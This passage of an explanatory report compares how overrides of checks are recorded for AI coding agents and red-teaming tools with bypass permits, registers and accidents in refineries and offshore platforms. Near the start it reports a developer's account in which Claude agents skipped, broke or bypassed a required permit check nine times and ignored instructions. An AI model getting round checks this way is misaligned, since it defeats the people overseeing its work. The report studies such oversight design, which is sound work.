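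Suppose 30 of 200 attacks succeed, a rate of 15%, and a reviewer then marks 20 of those 30 as safe. The rate falls to 5%. A manager who sees only the 5% can't tell whether the developers fixed 20 weaknesses or a reviewer changed 20 verdicts. With both rates and a list of the changed verdicts, someone else can examine those 20 attacks. Drug laboratories have rules against obscuring earlier entries for much the same reason.

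Palo Alto Networks keeps the judge's first verdict, but it also uses reviewers' corrections as feedback for the judge on later scans of the same system. If a reviewer wrongly marks a successful attack as safe, the judge may pass a similar one next time, and no failure will be recorded. A lower attack success rate on the next scan could therefore mean that the agent is safer or that the judge is more lenient. To tell which, a team could have someone grade a sample of the later responses without seeing the judge's verdicts.

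The tool also omits attacks that end in an error when it calculates the success rate, so a report should give the number of those attacks next to the rate.

### A permit check that agents went around

These records are useful only if the check runs. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a check that agents could often avoid. Meiklejohn was building an app with Claude and wanted to slow the agents down, so every proposed code change had to include a permit, a file that stated the scope and risk of the change and pointed to evidence that it worked. An automated job then checked the permit.

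Over about three weeks, agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times. Meiklejohn first added firmer wording to the agents' instructions, but the agents ignored it. The next fix was a script to block uploads without a permit, but it worked only where somebody had installed it. Later fixes mostly repaired earlier ones. One locked everybody out because each upload changed a file, which then blocked the upload.

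The permit was at first effectively a requested check, one that depends on the agent choosing to read a rule, install a script or fill in a form. An enforced check sits at a point that every change has to pass, such as the server that accepts the code. Meiklejohn compares the two to a sign that gives a parking garage's height limit and a steel bar hanging at the entrance. If an agent ignores a requested check, there may be no verdict, and the log looks as if no check applied. With an enforced check, the change waits for a verdict, so the record of any override can refer to the failure.

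After the permit check was enforced, the agents eventually filed their permits correctly, but one change with a valid permit and passing tests still left nearly every page of the app blank. The tests had looked at the page while it was loading, before the crash. The permit check had confirmed that the evidence existed, but not that it showed the change worked.

The blank pages appeared during a concert, when people were using the app. Undoing the change in the normal way would have meant waiting about ten minutes for the permit check and the other tests, so Meiklejohn restored an earlier version directly through the hosting service. This was sensible, but it bypassed the permit system, which presumably has no record of it. An enforced check needs a fast emergency override that records its use, because otherwise people will bypass the check in ways that aren't recorded.

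This is one developer's account of a personal project, in which Claude wrote most of the fixes and Meiklejohn was the only reviewer. It doesn't show how often agents ignore checks in general, or how each of the nine changes got through. But it is good evidence that written instructions alone don't enforce anything, since one agent that reads the rule and ignores it is enough to show that.

Lintel's *Override and audit log* documents the kind of quick override that Meiklejohn lacked. Lintel checks code when a developer commits it (saves it to the project's history). An override covers one run and requires a reason of at least eight characters, though Lintel doesn't check whether the reason makes sense. By default, Lintel still scans for passwords during an override and logs what it finds.

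Each override adds a log line with the time, the user, the checks and the reason. The sample line gives the commit as "pending", so an auditor may have to match the override to the commit by time. The log also stays out of the shared repository by default, so a team can't count its overrides unless it collects the log from each developer's machine.

### The tools side by side

| Tool | What is kept | Who may override | Reason required? | Does the override expire? |
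|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub push protection | Alert, reason and audit-log entry | By default, anyone with write access | Yes | After three hours, but GitHub doesn't block the same secret again |
| SARIF suppression | The finding, with the suppression attached | The format doesn't specify | No | No expiry field |
| pytest xfail | A separate XFAIL or XPASS result | Anyone who can edit the test | Usually not | No, but in strict mode an unexpected pass fails the suite |
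| Palo Alto Networks' red-teaming tool | Both verdicts, user and time; no documented copy of the first score | Reviewers of the report; no specific role documented | None documented | No, unless someone reverts it |
| Lintel | Log line with time, user, checks and reason | No restriction documented | Yes, at least eight characters | After one run |

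## Bypass permits and registers in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants often have to bypass a safety device for hours or days while they keep running. Operators control these bypasses with permits, a register and time limits, and their rules are much more detailed than those for coding agents.

### Trips and the reasons for bypassing them

A trip automatically shuts down a machine or part of a plant when a measurement passes a set limit. The sensors, computers and valves that carry out trips make up a safety instrumented system. According to IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the catalogue entry for the international standard IEC 61511, such a system must bring the process to a safe state or keep it there.

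*Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*, Deshpande's account of bypasses at a Total refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, uses a gasoline tank as an example. About once in ten years, somebody sends gasoline to the wrong tank. If the tank overflows, the gasoline could catch fire and kill a worker. When the level gets high, an alarm signals the operator to stop the flow. If that fails, a separate level sensor closes a valve on the filling line.

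The trip has a reliability rating of "safety integrity level 2", which means it should fail less than once in 100 times when needed. Suppose it fails once in 100 times, and the alarm and the operator together fail once in ten. The tank would then overflow about once in 10,000 years with the trip working, and once in 100 years without it. A three-day bypass would add about 80% of the tank's normal yearly risk of overflow.

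Plants still need bypasses. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2021), guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) and its Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), lists start-up, testing and repair among the reasons. Without a bypass, a trip that stops a pump when the flow is too low would also prevent the pump from starting, because a stopped pump has no flow. A sensor that is broken or being tested could also shut down a running plant.

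### What IEC 61511 requires

Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky*, and the engineering website Instrumentation Tools both quote the standard at length, with the same wording for the central clause, 16.2.4. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the related American standards committee since 1994, reads clauses 11.8.4 to 11.8.6 in a podcast. Elliott's employer and Kenexis sell bypass software, but that gives them little reason to misquote the clauses.

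| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 16.2.4 | The plant may run with a device in bypass only if a hazards analysis finds that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operating procedures must follow from this. |
| 11.8.5 | Compensating measures must keep the plant safe during repair and testing. |
| 11.8.4 | The company must define the maximum time in bypass. |
| 16.2.3 | Operators must know the procedures, the maximum time, and what to do before ending the bypass. |
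| 16.2.7 | A log must show the status of all bypasses. Each one needs authorisation and a visible indication. |
| 11.7.2.3 | Keys, passwords or similar means must prevent unauthorised bypasses. |
| 11.7.3.2 | Alarms and manual shutdown must keep working during a bypass. |

The standard leaves the number of hours to the company. Automatic time limits and a cap on simultaneous bypasses appear only in a note, as options for the designer to consider.

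Clause 11.7.3.2 matters most for recording overrides, because under it the operator still sees the level and hears the alarm while the bypass stops the sensor from closing the valve. By contrast, when a Claude Code user leaves auto mode, the classifier stops reviewing actions, so there are no verdicts to record. If it kept reviewing actions but couldn't block them, the log would show which ones it would have blocked.

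Engineers can also "force" a signal by fixing its value in the control software. In Kenexis's example, a forced level reading stays at 50% however full the tank is. This is closer to recording a failure as a pass, since anyone who relies on the reading sees a normal level. Clause 11.8.6 bans forcing in operating procedures and allows it in maintenance only under written procedures and access controls. Instrumentation Tools also quotes a requirement that staff announce the forcing or an alarm signal it.

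### Compensating measures

IEC 61511 defines a compensating measure as a planned, documented and temporary way of managing risk while the safety system is known to be degraded. The best option, according to Kenexis, is another device that does the same job and isn't in bypass. Without one, a person usually has to stand in. That person needs to know which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do, and needs enough time to do it. For example, a person can't replace an automatic trip if the tank would overflow two minutes after the alarm and the valve is a five-minute walk away.

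For the gasoline tank, Deshpande suggests that the operator confirm that the gasoline is going to the right tank, check that the whole delivery will fit, compare the rising level with the flow, and watch the level throughout. The first two measures make an overflow less likely to develop, and the other two help the operator notice one developing in time to stop it. But the tank's remaining protection is an alarm that the same operator has to answer. A distracted operator can miss both the alarm and the rising level they are supposed to watch in place of the trip, so measures that keep an overflow from developing are probably worth more here than extra watching.

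AIChE's guidance (2018) adds that if staff choose a substitute device just before a bypass, someone should inspect it and confirm that it works before the bypass begins. Plants don't always do this. A US Chemical Safety Board study of two acid releases in 2014 at the Tesoro refinery in Martinez, California, found that the refinery had relied on inadequate temporary equipment (cited in Process Improvement Institute, 2025).

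A company that turns off an agent's reviewing model might ask a person to approve every command instead. This would be a weak compensating measure if that person approved commands as carelessly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

### One bypass from request to return

Chevron's *Bypassing Critical Protections* (2018) sets out the bypass procedure for the company's refining and chemicals business. Wafra Joint Operations' *Bypassing Critical Equipment* introduces a similar standard for an oilfield in the zone shared by Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, where Chevron is a partner. The Wafra standard covers work by employees, their delegates and contractors, and applies to hardware and software bypasses.

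If a tank's level sensor reads full and the operator thinks it is broken, the operator first has to confirm the fault from other signs, because the sensor may be right. Deshpande applies this rule even to instruments with a history of poor reliability. It would be a good rule for agent checks too, because a check with many false alarms can still be right about the next failure.

Chevron also requires staff to consider alternatives, which here might mean filling a different tank. If they still need the bypass, they assess the risk and prepare a permit with the authorised period and the necessary signatures. The Port Arthur form records:

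- the bypass number and status, the instrument, and the equipment affected
- the type of bypass, the reason and the repair order
- whether the bypass leaves equipment without protection against excess pressure
- where and how somebody installed it, with their name and the time
- the compensating measures, and a supervisor's signature that they are in place

An authorised person then fetches the key or code, which Chevron requires staff to keep secured, and applies the bypass. A tag or electronic flag marks the bypass, which also goes into a control-room register that anyone can consult, whatever their role. If no equivalent device covers the same danger, a qualified person must monitor the tank continually and be able to provide the same protection by hand. Somebody must also review the bypass at set intervals and document the review.

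A bypass may outlast the shift, so the next crew has to know about it. At Port Arthur, staff record each bypass in the supervisor's report and the handover books, and tell the next shift in person. The control room operator, the shift supervisor and the outside operator used to keep separate paper copies of the form, which could show different statuses for the same bypass. The refinery therefore introduced an electronic form, along with a database where operators can look up the purpose of each trip and suitable compensating measures.

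After the repair, Chevron requires a defined process for confirming that the protection works again. Staff also have to check the current reading before they end the bypass, because a working trip will shut the plant down at once if the level is over the limit. Elliott describes software from Schneider Electric that blocks the removal of a bypass while the level is over the limit. The crew then tells everyone affected that the device is back in service.

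Chevron's sites must keep the records for at least six months, or longer if the law or another company rule requires it. That minimum is short for an audit, because someone who examined the register once a year could find half the entries gone.

### Who approves and who checks

Chevron's standard requires people to authorise a bypass, apply it, review it while it is in place, and confirm afterwards that the protection works again. It doesn't require a different person for each job. A supervisor doing all four jobs under pressure to keep the plant running could approve a bypass, judge its compensating measures adequate and later report the device restored without anyone else checking. GitHub's default for leaked passwords has a similar weakness.

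Port Arthur divides the work between several people. The equipment's owner signs the form, the installer adds their name, and a supervisor confirms the compensating measures. Each renewal needs the owner, the control room operator and a supervisor, but the form allows someone else to sign for the shift supervisor if the supervisor knows about the bypass and has agreed.

More signatures don't guarantee more scrutiny. CCPS warns that time pressure and complicated jobs can lead the people who authorise permits to adopt a "seems OK to proceed" mindset. If all the signatories want the plant back at full output quickly, another signature may add very little scrutiny.

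### The 72-hour limit

Under Chevron's standard, a bypass that lasts more than 72 hours must go through management of change, the formal procedure for reviewing and approving changes to a plant. The rule prevents a temporary bypass from becoming permanent through neglect. After three days, the company has to consider whether it would accept a plant without the bypassed trip, which is a bigger decision than whether to allow a repair.

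Chevron's standard doesn't specify whether removing a bypass and applying it again restarts the 72-hour limit. If the limit restarts, a crew could restore the device for a minute every third day. A device that was out of service for 12 days would appear in the register as four bypasses, each within the limit. A site could prevent this by adding up each device's bypassed hours. A coding tool with daily exemptions would have the same problem if users could renew them every morning.

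The 72-hour figure comes from working hours. Marszal of Kenexis explains that if a device failed at 5:30 p.m. on a Friday, the day shift could fix it on Monday. Engineers then used 72 hours in their reliability calculations as the longest permitted repair time. A bypass longer than 72 hours therefore breaks an assumption behind the plant's safety case, even though nobody derived the number from the danger.

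*Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed* (Bridges, 2022) instead bases the time limit on the reliability of the independent protection layer (IPL), such as the tank's trip. Engineers estimate failure probabilities only to the nearest power of ten, so a layer rated to fail 1 time in 100 keeps that rating until its failure probability reaches about 3 in 100. That leaves a margin of 2 percentage points. A bypassed layer fails every time it is needed, so it can be bypassed for 2% of the year, or 7.3 days.

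| Rule | Longest bypass | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Port Arthur refinery | 60 hours (five shifts) | Authorisation for extended use, or a long-term plan |
| Chevron | 72 hours | Management of change |
| Mosaic | 7 days | A new permit |
| Bridges, protection that fails 1 time in 10 | 73 days | |
| Bridges, 1 time in 100 | 7.3 days | |
| Bridges, 1 time in 1,000 | 0.73 days (about 17.5 hours) | |

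By this calculation, 72 hours is about four times too long for the most reliable protection and much stricter than necessary for the least reliable. A limit that depends on the device makes more sense than a single limit. But Bridges' figures are generous, since they allow the probability of failure to triple before anyone has to act. Each figure is also a fraction of a year, so repeated bypasses of the same device would count toward the same limit.

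The rules also differ in what happens when a bypass reaches its time limit. At Port Arthur, a shift supervisor or superintendent can authorise extended use, so the people who allowed the bypass may also decide whether to extend it. At the fertiliser company Mosaic, the *EHSS North America Business Critical EHS Device Bypass Permit* requires a new permit after seven days. Someone then has to approve the bypass again each week, but the device could be out of service for months unless somebody adds up the permits. Management of change is slower and harder to repeat out of habit. Process Improvement Institute reports that all the companies it works with require it for any temporary bypass of critical equipment, without a 72-hour grace period.

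### Upsets and simultaneous bypasses

Chevron prohibits staff from bypassing a protection to maintain production during an upset, when the plant is behaving abnormally. The protection is most likely to be needed during an upset, but operators also have the strongest motive to disable it then, because a shutdown is close and would be expensive. Staff also may not bypass a protection to postpone its scheduled inspection.

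Port Arthur is less strict. Deshpande allows a bypass in a developing upset if the cause is known, staff have a well-practised way to bring the plant back under control, and the right people approve it, but never allows one if the cause is unknown. This rule may avoid some needless shutdowns, but it depends on operators judging correctly, in a hurry, that they understand the problem. Chevron's rule is safer because operators don't have to make that judgement.

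A ban of this kind shouldn't stop anyone from making the plant safe, so manual shutdown has to keep working during a bypass. Meiklejohn's emergency during the concert was similar, since the aim was to return to a working version of the app.

Chevron also allows staff to bypass only the minimum number of protections in a system at once. Each permit assumes that the other protections work. Suppose one crew bypasses the gasoline tank's trip and relies on the alarm, while another bypasses the alarm and relies on the trip. Each permit looks reasonable on its own, but the tank has no automatic protection and could overflow if somebody sends gasoline to it by mistake. A shared register makes the conflict visible, and Port Arthur's database helps by listing the other protections that each trip's risk assessment relied on.

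### Exceptions to the permit rules

Chevron's standard doesn't apply to the testing or maintenance of a sensor if all of these conditions hold:

- the bypass lasts no more than 30 minutes
- field and control room staff stay in constant contact
- no other bypass is active in the area, system or piece of equipment
- a written, risk-based test procedure exists for the device

This is reasonable, since requiring a full permit for a ten-minute test would encourage people to ignore the permit system. But if these tests also stay out of the register, an auditor can't tell whether a test ever ran for two hours instead of 30 minutes, or whether someone bypassed the same troublesome sensor every day and called it a test. Adding a single log line per test would take little effort.

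Chevron and Wafra Joint Operations also exempt start-up bypasses that end automatically after a set delay. Port Arthur requires no risk assessment form for a start-up bypass either, on the grounds that the trip has already activated and staff are watching the plant closely. Staff must remove the bypass as soon as the readings are stable. This is weaker than a timer because somebody has to remember to do it at a busy moment.

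### Designing bypasses out

CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* recommends that engineers design plants to need fewer bypasses. They can choose protections that don't get in the way of start-up, schedule tests for planned shutdowns, and install spare sensors. If any two of three sensors can trip the valve, a technician can repair one while the other two still protect the tank.

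Where a start-up bypass is unavoidable, CCPS advises automating it with a timer that restores the protection after a set period, even if everyone has forgotten about the bypass. A slow start-up may outlast the timer and trip the plant unnecessarily, but that is usually better than leaving a protective device off for a month. Claude Code has no such timer to restore auto mode after a user leaves it.

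A timer doesn't help with a long repair, because the device isn't ready to return to service. For permits that last many hours, CCPS recommends rechecking that nearby conditions haven't changed much and that the compensating measures still work.

### How well the rules work

Little published evidence shows that permits and registers prevent accidents. Deshpande reports better handovers and more competent operators at Port Arthur after the changes, but gives no figures from before or after. The case for these rules therefore rests mostly on engineering judgement and on what inspectors and accident investigators have found when companies neglected them.

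A plant can at least compare its register with its own assumptions. Kenexis gives the example of a plant with 100 safety instruments, each expected to fail once in 20 years and to take 72 hours to repair. That makes five failures and 360 hours of bypass a year. If the register shows 900 hours, the instruments may be failing more often than expected, repairs may be taking too long, or people may be using bypasses for something else. Even a total below 360 hours can include bypasses that had nothing to do with repair, because most repairs should take much less than 72 hours.

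The same comparison would work for agent checks. If a careful review of a sample suggests that a third of a check's failures are false alarms, people should override about 20 out of 60 failures. A team that finds 45 overrides would need to explain the extra 25 or so.

A lack of accidents is weak evidence that a bypass was safe. CCPS warns that bypasses without consequences can give staff a false sense of security, leading them to reason that an accident won't happen now because it hasn't happened before. On the figures assumed for the gasoline tank, a crew that left the trip off for a year with no compensating measures would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing go wrong.

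## What inspectors found in offshore bypass records in 2025

Offshore oil and gas platforms have trips much like those in refineries, and a federal rule limits when crews in US waters may bypass them. In 2025 the regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), inspected five platforms to see how crews handled bypasses. It found poor records on several of them. One platform was producing with its whole safety system in bypass, and its operator didn't know. (In July 2026, the Department of the Interior merged BSEE into a new agency, the Marine Minerals Administration.)

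### What the rule requires

Under 30 CFR 250.869, *General platform operations* (current text in eCFR), a crew may take a safety device out of service only temporarily, and only for start-up, maintenance or testing. The crew may bypass only the minimum number of devices and must mark each one with a visual indicator. Someone must monitor the bypassed functions until the devices are back in service.

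How a person monitors a bypassed device depends on the safety system. If the system runs mainly on air pressure or simple electrical circuits, the person has to stand at the control panel, the device, or the equipment it protects. If a computer runs the system, the person works at a control station and stays in constant contact with the crew doing the job. In both cases, the person must be able to see the operating conditions and shut in the process (stop the flow of oil and gas) if something goes wrong, which makes them a compensating measure for the bypassed device.

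The rule is stricter for systems that protect the whole platform, such as emergency shutdown, fire and gas detection, ventilation, and the safety valves inside wells. An operator needs the regulator's approval before bypassing any part of these systems for start-up, apart from routine steps such as a manual reset. If a crew bypasses part of the emergency shutdown system for maintenance, it must provide equivalent protection in the meantime.

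The section sets no time limit and doesn't mention a log, although IEC 61511 requires both. Its substance hasn't changed since the inspections. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) changed only how the section cites an industry standard.

Inspectors enforce the rule with a standard question, P-103 (BSEE, 2024). They ask whether each bypassed device is out of service for one of the three permitted reasons, and whether the crew has flagged it and is monitoring it. BSEE's *Production Operations* (2016) instructs inspectors to look for devices that are out of service, check for flags and for people monitoring them, and then ask the operator for the reasons. Because inspectors start with the equipment, they can find bypasses that nobody entered in the register.

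### Missing entries and missing audits

In Safety Alert 501, BSEE (2025) reported on five production platforms in the Gulf, each with a different operator. Inspectors had already cited several violations of the bypass rules that year, and companies were interpreting the rules differently.

Policies at several of the companies required crews to flag out-of-service devices and track bypasses, but the crews didn't adequately document the bypasses, either electronically or on paper. On several platforms, the data historian also wasn't working. A historian is software that stores a timed record of readings, alarms and operators' actions, so it could have filled in some of the missing entries. BSEE doesn't report whether any platform had both problems. On a platform that did, nobody could have worked out later how often or for how long the crew had bypassed a device.

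The procedures at several companies also called for staff to audit whether crews followed the bypass rules, then write up and share the results. Inspectors received no such audits for these platforms. Perhaps nobody had done them, or perhaps the company couldn't find the results. An audit that compared even a few devices with the log would probably have exposed the missing entries.

### Bypasses broader than the job

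Many pressure sensors send their reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. Suppose 4 milliamps means 0 psi (pounds per square inch), 20 means 1,000 psi, and the sensor trips below 200 psi or above 800. At start-up the pressure is close to zero, so only the low trip interferes with starting up. With a standard bypass, the operator can switch off that trip alone and leave the high trip working.

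A "maintenance bypass" switches off both trips and also prevents a shutdown if the sensor develops a fault or loses power. BSEE found that operators commonly used this broad bypass for every purpose, because it worked for start-up, maintenance and testing and prevented nuisance trips (shutdowns without a real danger). In some start-ups, it unnecessarily disabled the high-pressure protection, which broke the rule that operators bypass only the minimum number of devices. Claude Code users who allow every command that begins with "python" similarly give up protection for convenience.

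Even if the crew filled in the register every time, it could fail to show whether a bypass was narrow or broad, because "pressure sensor, start-up" describes both. The entry has to name the trips that are disabled. The form at the Port Arthur refinery at least has a field for the type of bypass.

Some platforms also had "group bypass selectors", which bypass several devices at once. These are useful for some jobs, but in most cases only the control room operator's competence kept the number of bypassed devices to a minimum. One operator, for example, had no preset list of the bypasses needed for common jobs.

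The Marine Minerals Administration's *Improvements Needed in Verify Production Safety System Training Competency* (2026) describes a later inspection of 16 facilities, in which inspectors gave 53 written tests on safety equipment. The average score was about 80%, and 20 people scored below that. One weak topic was the purpose of the chart that shows what each safety device does. An operator would need that chart to work out what a group selector disables. Where training companies shared their results, the same workers had averaged 95% on the companies' tests and 81% on the regulator's. The regulator's test may have been harder, but an employer who relied on the training records would have had no warning of these gaps.

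### Nuisance trips and the meaning of "maintenance"

Some operators kept devices in bypass for long periods, including devices on sumps (tanks that collect drained liquids) and emergency shutdown stations at the boat landing. They told inspectors that waves and weather caused nuisance trips and alarms. That may well be true, but it isn't one of the three permitted reasons for a bypass. It is also a poor reason to disable an emergency shutdown station, because someone at the boat landing who saw a fire might then be unable to shut the platform down. If waves keep setting off a device, the operator should fix, shield or move it.

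One operator allowed some bypasses to last 12 hours after only a conversation with the control room operator and the offshore installation manager, who is in charge of the platform. A conversation leaves no record of why the bypass began or when it should end. That is a bigger problem than the 12-hour duration, which is short compared with Chevron's 72-hour limit.

Several operators also let crews bypass devices for "repair" and "troubleshooting". The rule uses neither word, and the companies' procedures didn't define "maintenance" well. Repair seems to count as maintenance, since BSEE refers operators to an industry standard under which a maintenance bypass lets a crew repair a failed or failing device without upsetting the process. Troubleshooting is less clear, because a technician may need to bypass a sensor while looking for a fault, but a crew could also use the word when nobody is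 working on the sensor and they just want the trips to stop.

The regulator didn't rule out either reason. It recommended that the log include the reason for each bypass and its start and end times, with documents showing the repair or troubleshooting work. This is a sensible way to tell which reason applies. If a sensor has been in bypass for "troubleshooting" for a week and there is no work order, the crew is probably just avoiding nuisance trips.

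### A platform producing without its safety system

In the most serious case, a platform was offline for construction, and the project team needed to bypass groups of safety devices. The team did this by changing the ladder logic, the program that determines what the platform's controller does when a sensor trips. Nobody reversed the changes before the platform went back online, so entire groups of devices were still in bypass, and the operator didn't know. According to BSEE, the operator had mistakenly bypassed the entire safety system while the platform was producing.

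The alert doesn't mention any harm, and it doesn't give the length of the bypass or explain how anyone discovered it.

This is more dangerous than a bypass the crew knows about. A crew that knows a high-pressure trip is off can watch the pressure and shut the process in by hand. This crew had no reason to do so, because it would have expected the trips to work. A 72-hour limit wouldn't have helped, because nobody would have known the time was running out. The bypass may not have appeared on the control room's screens, since the team had edited the program itself.

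BSEE recommends that operators document such changes, make sure someone reverses them before the project ends, and show every bypassed device on control screens. I would add a test before restart, and inspectors already have a suitable one.

Following BSEE's inspection guide, inspectors check that a valve or other shutdown device responds when a sensor signals an abnormal condition, and that it closes within 45 seconds. This test would have revealed the bypass because the signal has to pass through the controller's program. Separate tests of the sensor and the valve could both have succeeded despite the bypass.

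The figure of one platform in five can't be read as a rate for the industry. BSEE's *Risk based inspection program* directs inspections at targeted facilities, and BSEE said in 2019 that staff looked for trends in violations and incidents to guide these inspections. The 2025 inspection followed a run of bypass violations, so the five platforms may well have been worse than average. Even if they had been picked at random, one such case would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%, at the 95% confidence level. For most of the other findings, the alert uses only words such as "several" and "multiple" instead of counts. The inspection is still good evidence that a company can have a written bypass policy and still have an incomplete register.

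### A zip tie and three penalties

Some bypasses involve no software. BSEE's *Improperly Bypassed Safety Device Poses Work and Environmental Hazards* (2020), Safety Alert 377, describes a high-level sensor that inspectors found on December 30, 2019, disabled with a zip tie. No electronic register would show this bypass, because the controller would presumably keep receiving a normal signal while the liquid rose. The effect is the same as forcing a signal in the control software, but there is no software change to find.

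*Civil Penalties Program* (2025), from the regulator BSEE, includes a similar case. In July 2018, inspectors found a plastic tie holding a well's safety valve control line in the closed position, which bypassed the valve. The bypass had no flag, and nobody was actively monitoring it. Fieldwood Energy paid a civil penalty of $26,750.

Two older cases appear in BSEE's list for fiscal 2017. ANKOR Energy paid $52,000 because it ran a platform with nobody on board while the master control panel was in bypass. Northshore Offshore Group's crew was permitted to bypass equipment for maintenance but didn't monitor it properly. The high-level sensor couldn't detect the rising liquid, and oil or gas liquids spilled into the Gulf. Northshore paid $78,750, which also covered the spill.

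These penalty lists are a poor guide to how often crews break the rule. Inspectors issued more than 40 P-103 violations in the three years before the 2020 alert, but the fiscal 2019 list contains only two penalties for bypassed devices. The newest list, BSEE's *Civil Penalties Program* (2026), has no penalties under 250.869. Its violations date from 2022 to 2024, before the inspections behind Safety Alert 501, so it doesn't show that crews have improved.

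### Comparing the register with the devices

A register shows only the bypasses that someone entered, so somebody has to compare it with the devices themselves. In its 2020 alert, BSEE recommended regular "bypassed safety device hunts" with written results. Different bypasses need different searches:

| How someone disabled the device | Would the control room show a bypass? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
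| Used the bypass function but made no log entry | Yes, if the screens show all bypasses | Compare the screens and the historian with the register |
| Changed the ladder logic | Perhaps not | Compare the program with the approved version, or test from sensor to valve |
| Attached a zip tie to a sensor | No | Look at the device, or test whether it responds to a real change in level |

Each open entry in the register should also be checked against its device. If the device is back in service but the entry is still open, the register overstates the hours in bypass, and staff may start to ignore open entries.

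A hunt finds only the bypasses in place on the day of the hunt. If a crew leaves a device in bypass for three days without recording it, a monthly hunt on a random day has about a 10% chance of finding it. A working data historian can reveal short bypasses made through the control system, but it would probably miss a zip tie that somebody removed before the hunt. A company depends on workers to report physical bypasses like that. The 2020 alert therefore also advises companies to find out whether employees feel pressured to bypass safety devices.

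A team that runs coding agents could look for unrecorded bypasses in a similar way, by comparing the settings in force on each machine with the team's override register. It could also submit a harmless action that a check should reject. If the action goes through and the register has no entry for that check, the team has found either a bypass that nobody recorded or a check that doesn't work.

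## Three accidents in which trips or alarms had been inhibited

BSEE reported no harm from the bypasses it found in 2025, but people had overridden or inhibited safety devices before explosions at a sterilization plant in 2004, a pesticide plant in 2008 and a drilling rig in 2010. The supervisor at the sterilization plant didn't understand the danger, operators at the pesticide plant were working around a weak heater, and the rig's crew didn't want false alarms to wake people.

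### A skipped gas wash at Sterigenics

Sterigenics sterilizes medical products such as syringes and catheters with ethylene oxide, a gas that can burn at any concentration above 2.6%. At the company's plant in Ontario, California, a computer ran each cycle in a sealed steel chamber. It let in the gas, held it there for a set time, and pumped much of it to a scrubber, which removed it with acid. The computer then washed the chamber several times with nitrogen or air. An operator opened the door a few inches only after these washes. Opening the door also opened a vent at the back, which led to an oxidizer that destroyed the last traces of gas with an open flame.

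The gas washes therefore kept an explosive mixture away from the flame. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report *Sterigenics* (2006), operators could press a button to abort a cycle, but the washes would still run. Any other change to the sequence required a manager's password.

On August 19, 2004, two technicians were looking for a fault in how one chamber took in gas. They ran a successful test with 125 pounds of gas and no products inside. They wanted to get the chamber back into production quickly, so they asked the maintenance supervisor if they could skip the washes. The supervisor agreed and told one of them the password. The technician entered it and opened the door minutes later.

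About 50 pounds of gas was still in the chamber. Some of it reached the flame and ignited, the fire ran back through the duct, and the chamber exploded. Flying glass injured four people in the control room. One of the chamber's doors, which weighed more than 4,000 pounds, landed about 75 feet away. Three to seven people normally worked in that area, but by luck nobody was there.

The first pumping removes only 55% to 60% of the gas, which leaves 50 to 56 of the 125 pounds. Of the ten employees the investigators interviewed, only managers and senior engineers knew this. The supervisor and the technician both thought the first pumping had removed all the gas and the washes only cleared out gas the products had absorbed, which would mean an empty chamber needed no washes.

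The supervisor was authorized to override the program. Senior managers had assumed that anyone in that job knew enough to use the password without supervision. A 1997 training session had covered the point, but the supervisor joined the company later, and even that session hadn't distinguished between full and empty chambers.

The chamber's sensors measured pressure, not gas concentration, so no instrument could have revealed the mistake in time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board estimated that the chamber held about 18% ethylene oxide, roughly seven times the lowest concentration that burns. Sterigenics used a suitable gas monitor on some of its sterilizers, but not on this one. Detectors outside the chamber sounded when the door opened, but by then it was too late to shut down the oxidizer.

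In the plant's first hazard analysis, in 1993, the team listed the consequence of the door opening with gas inside as "no effect" because the automatic controls would prevent harm. That answer holds only if nobody can override the controls.

The investigators describe a spoken request and a password given aloud, but they mention no written permission or reason. They could still establish that someone had used the password to end the cycle early. Because the supervisor had shared the password, a log of its use alone couldn't have identified who typed the command.

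California's workplace safety agency cited Sterigenics for failing to follow operating procedures and train staff, and fined it $36,000. The company appealed the fines. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that everyone with a manager's password be trained to use it safely. It also recommended that the plant consider measuring the gas directly and connecting the monitor to alarms or to interlocks, which block a step until conditions are safe. The Board asked the state to inspect similar plants as well. According to the Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013), inspectors found interlocks and other safety devices at three plants and appropriate measures at two more. The presence of interlocks is weak reassurance, because the chamber that exploded also had them and employees with a manager's password could override them.

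### A bypassed interlock at Bayer CropScience

Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, made an insecticide called methomyl. The liquid waste still contained some methomyl, so the plant fed it into a "residue treater", a 4,500-gallon vessel of hot solvent in which the methomyl broke down, giving off heat. At about 135 °C, methomyl breaks down almost as soon as it enters the vessel, but at lower temperatures it can build up and then react all at once, faster than the vessel can release the pressure.

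Interlocks were supposed to keep the feed valve closed until the solvent was hot enough and circulating. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), operators said the heater could reach only about 130 °C, so some of them bypassed the temperature interlock at startup and opened the valve by hand when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target. The reaction then supplied the remaining heat. Operators got used to doing this because it had worked before.

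Changing a safety interlock required a password that the operators didn't have. Supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass safety devices that caused trouble during startup. Operators could therefore use a supervisor's access without asking a supervisor about the particular bypass.

On August 28, 2008, the crew was restarting the unit after a long shutdown, with a new control system and a new treater. Nobody had filled the treater with solvent or heated it. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and the programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. At about 4 a.m., an operator opened the feed valve into the nearly empty vessel. By early evening, the contents were still only 60 to 65 °C. Then the temperature and pressure began to climb. The control room sent two workers to find out why, and at 10:33 p.m. the treater exploded. One died at the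 scene and the other 41 days later. County officials told more than 40,000 people to stay indoors.

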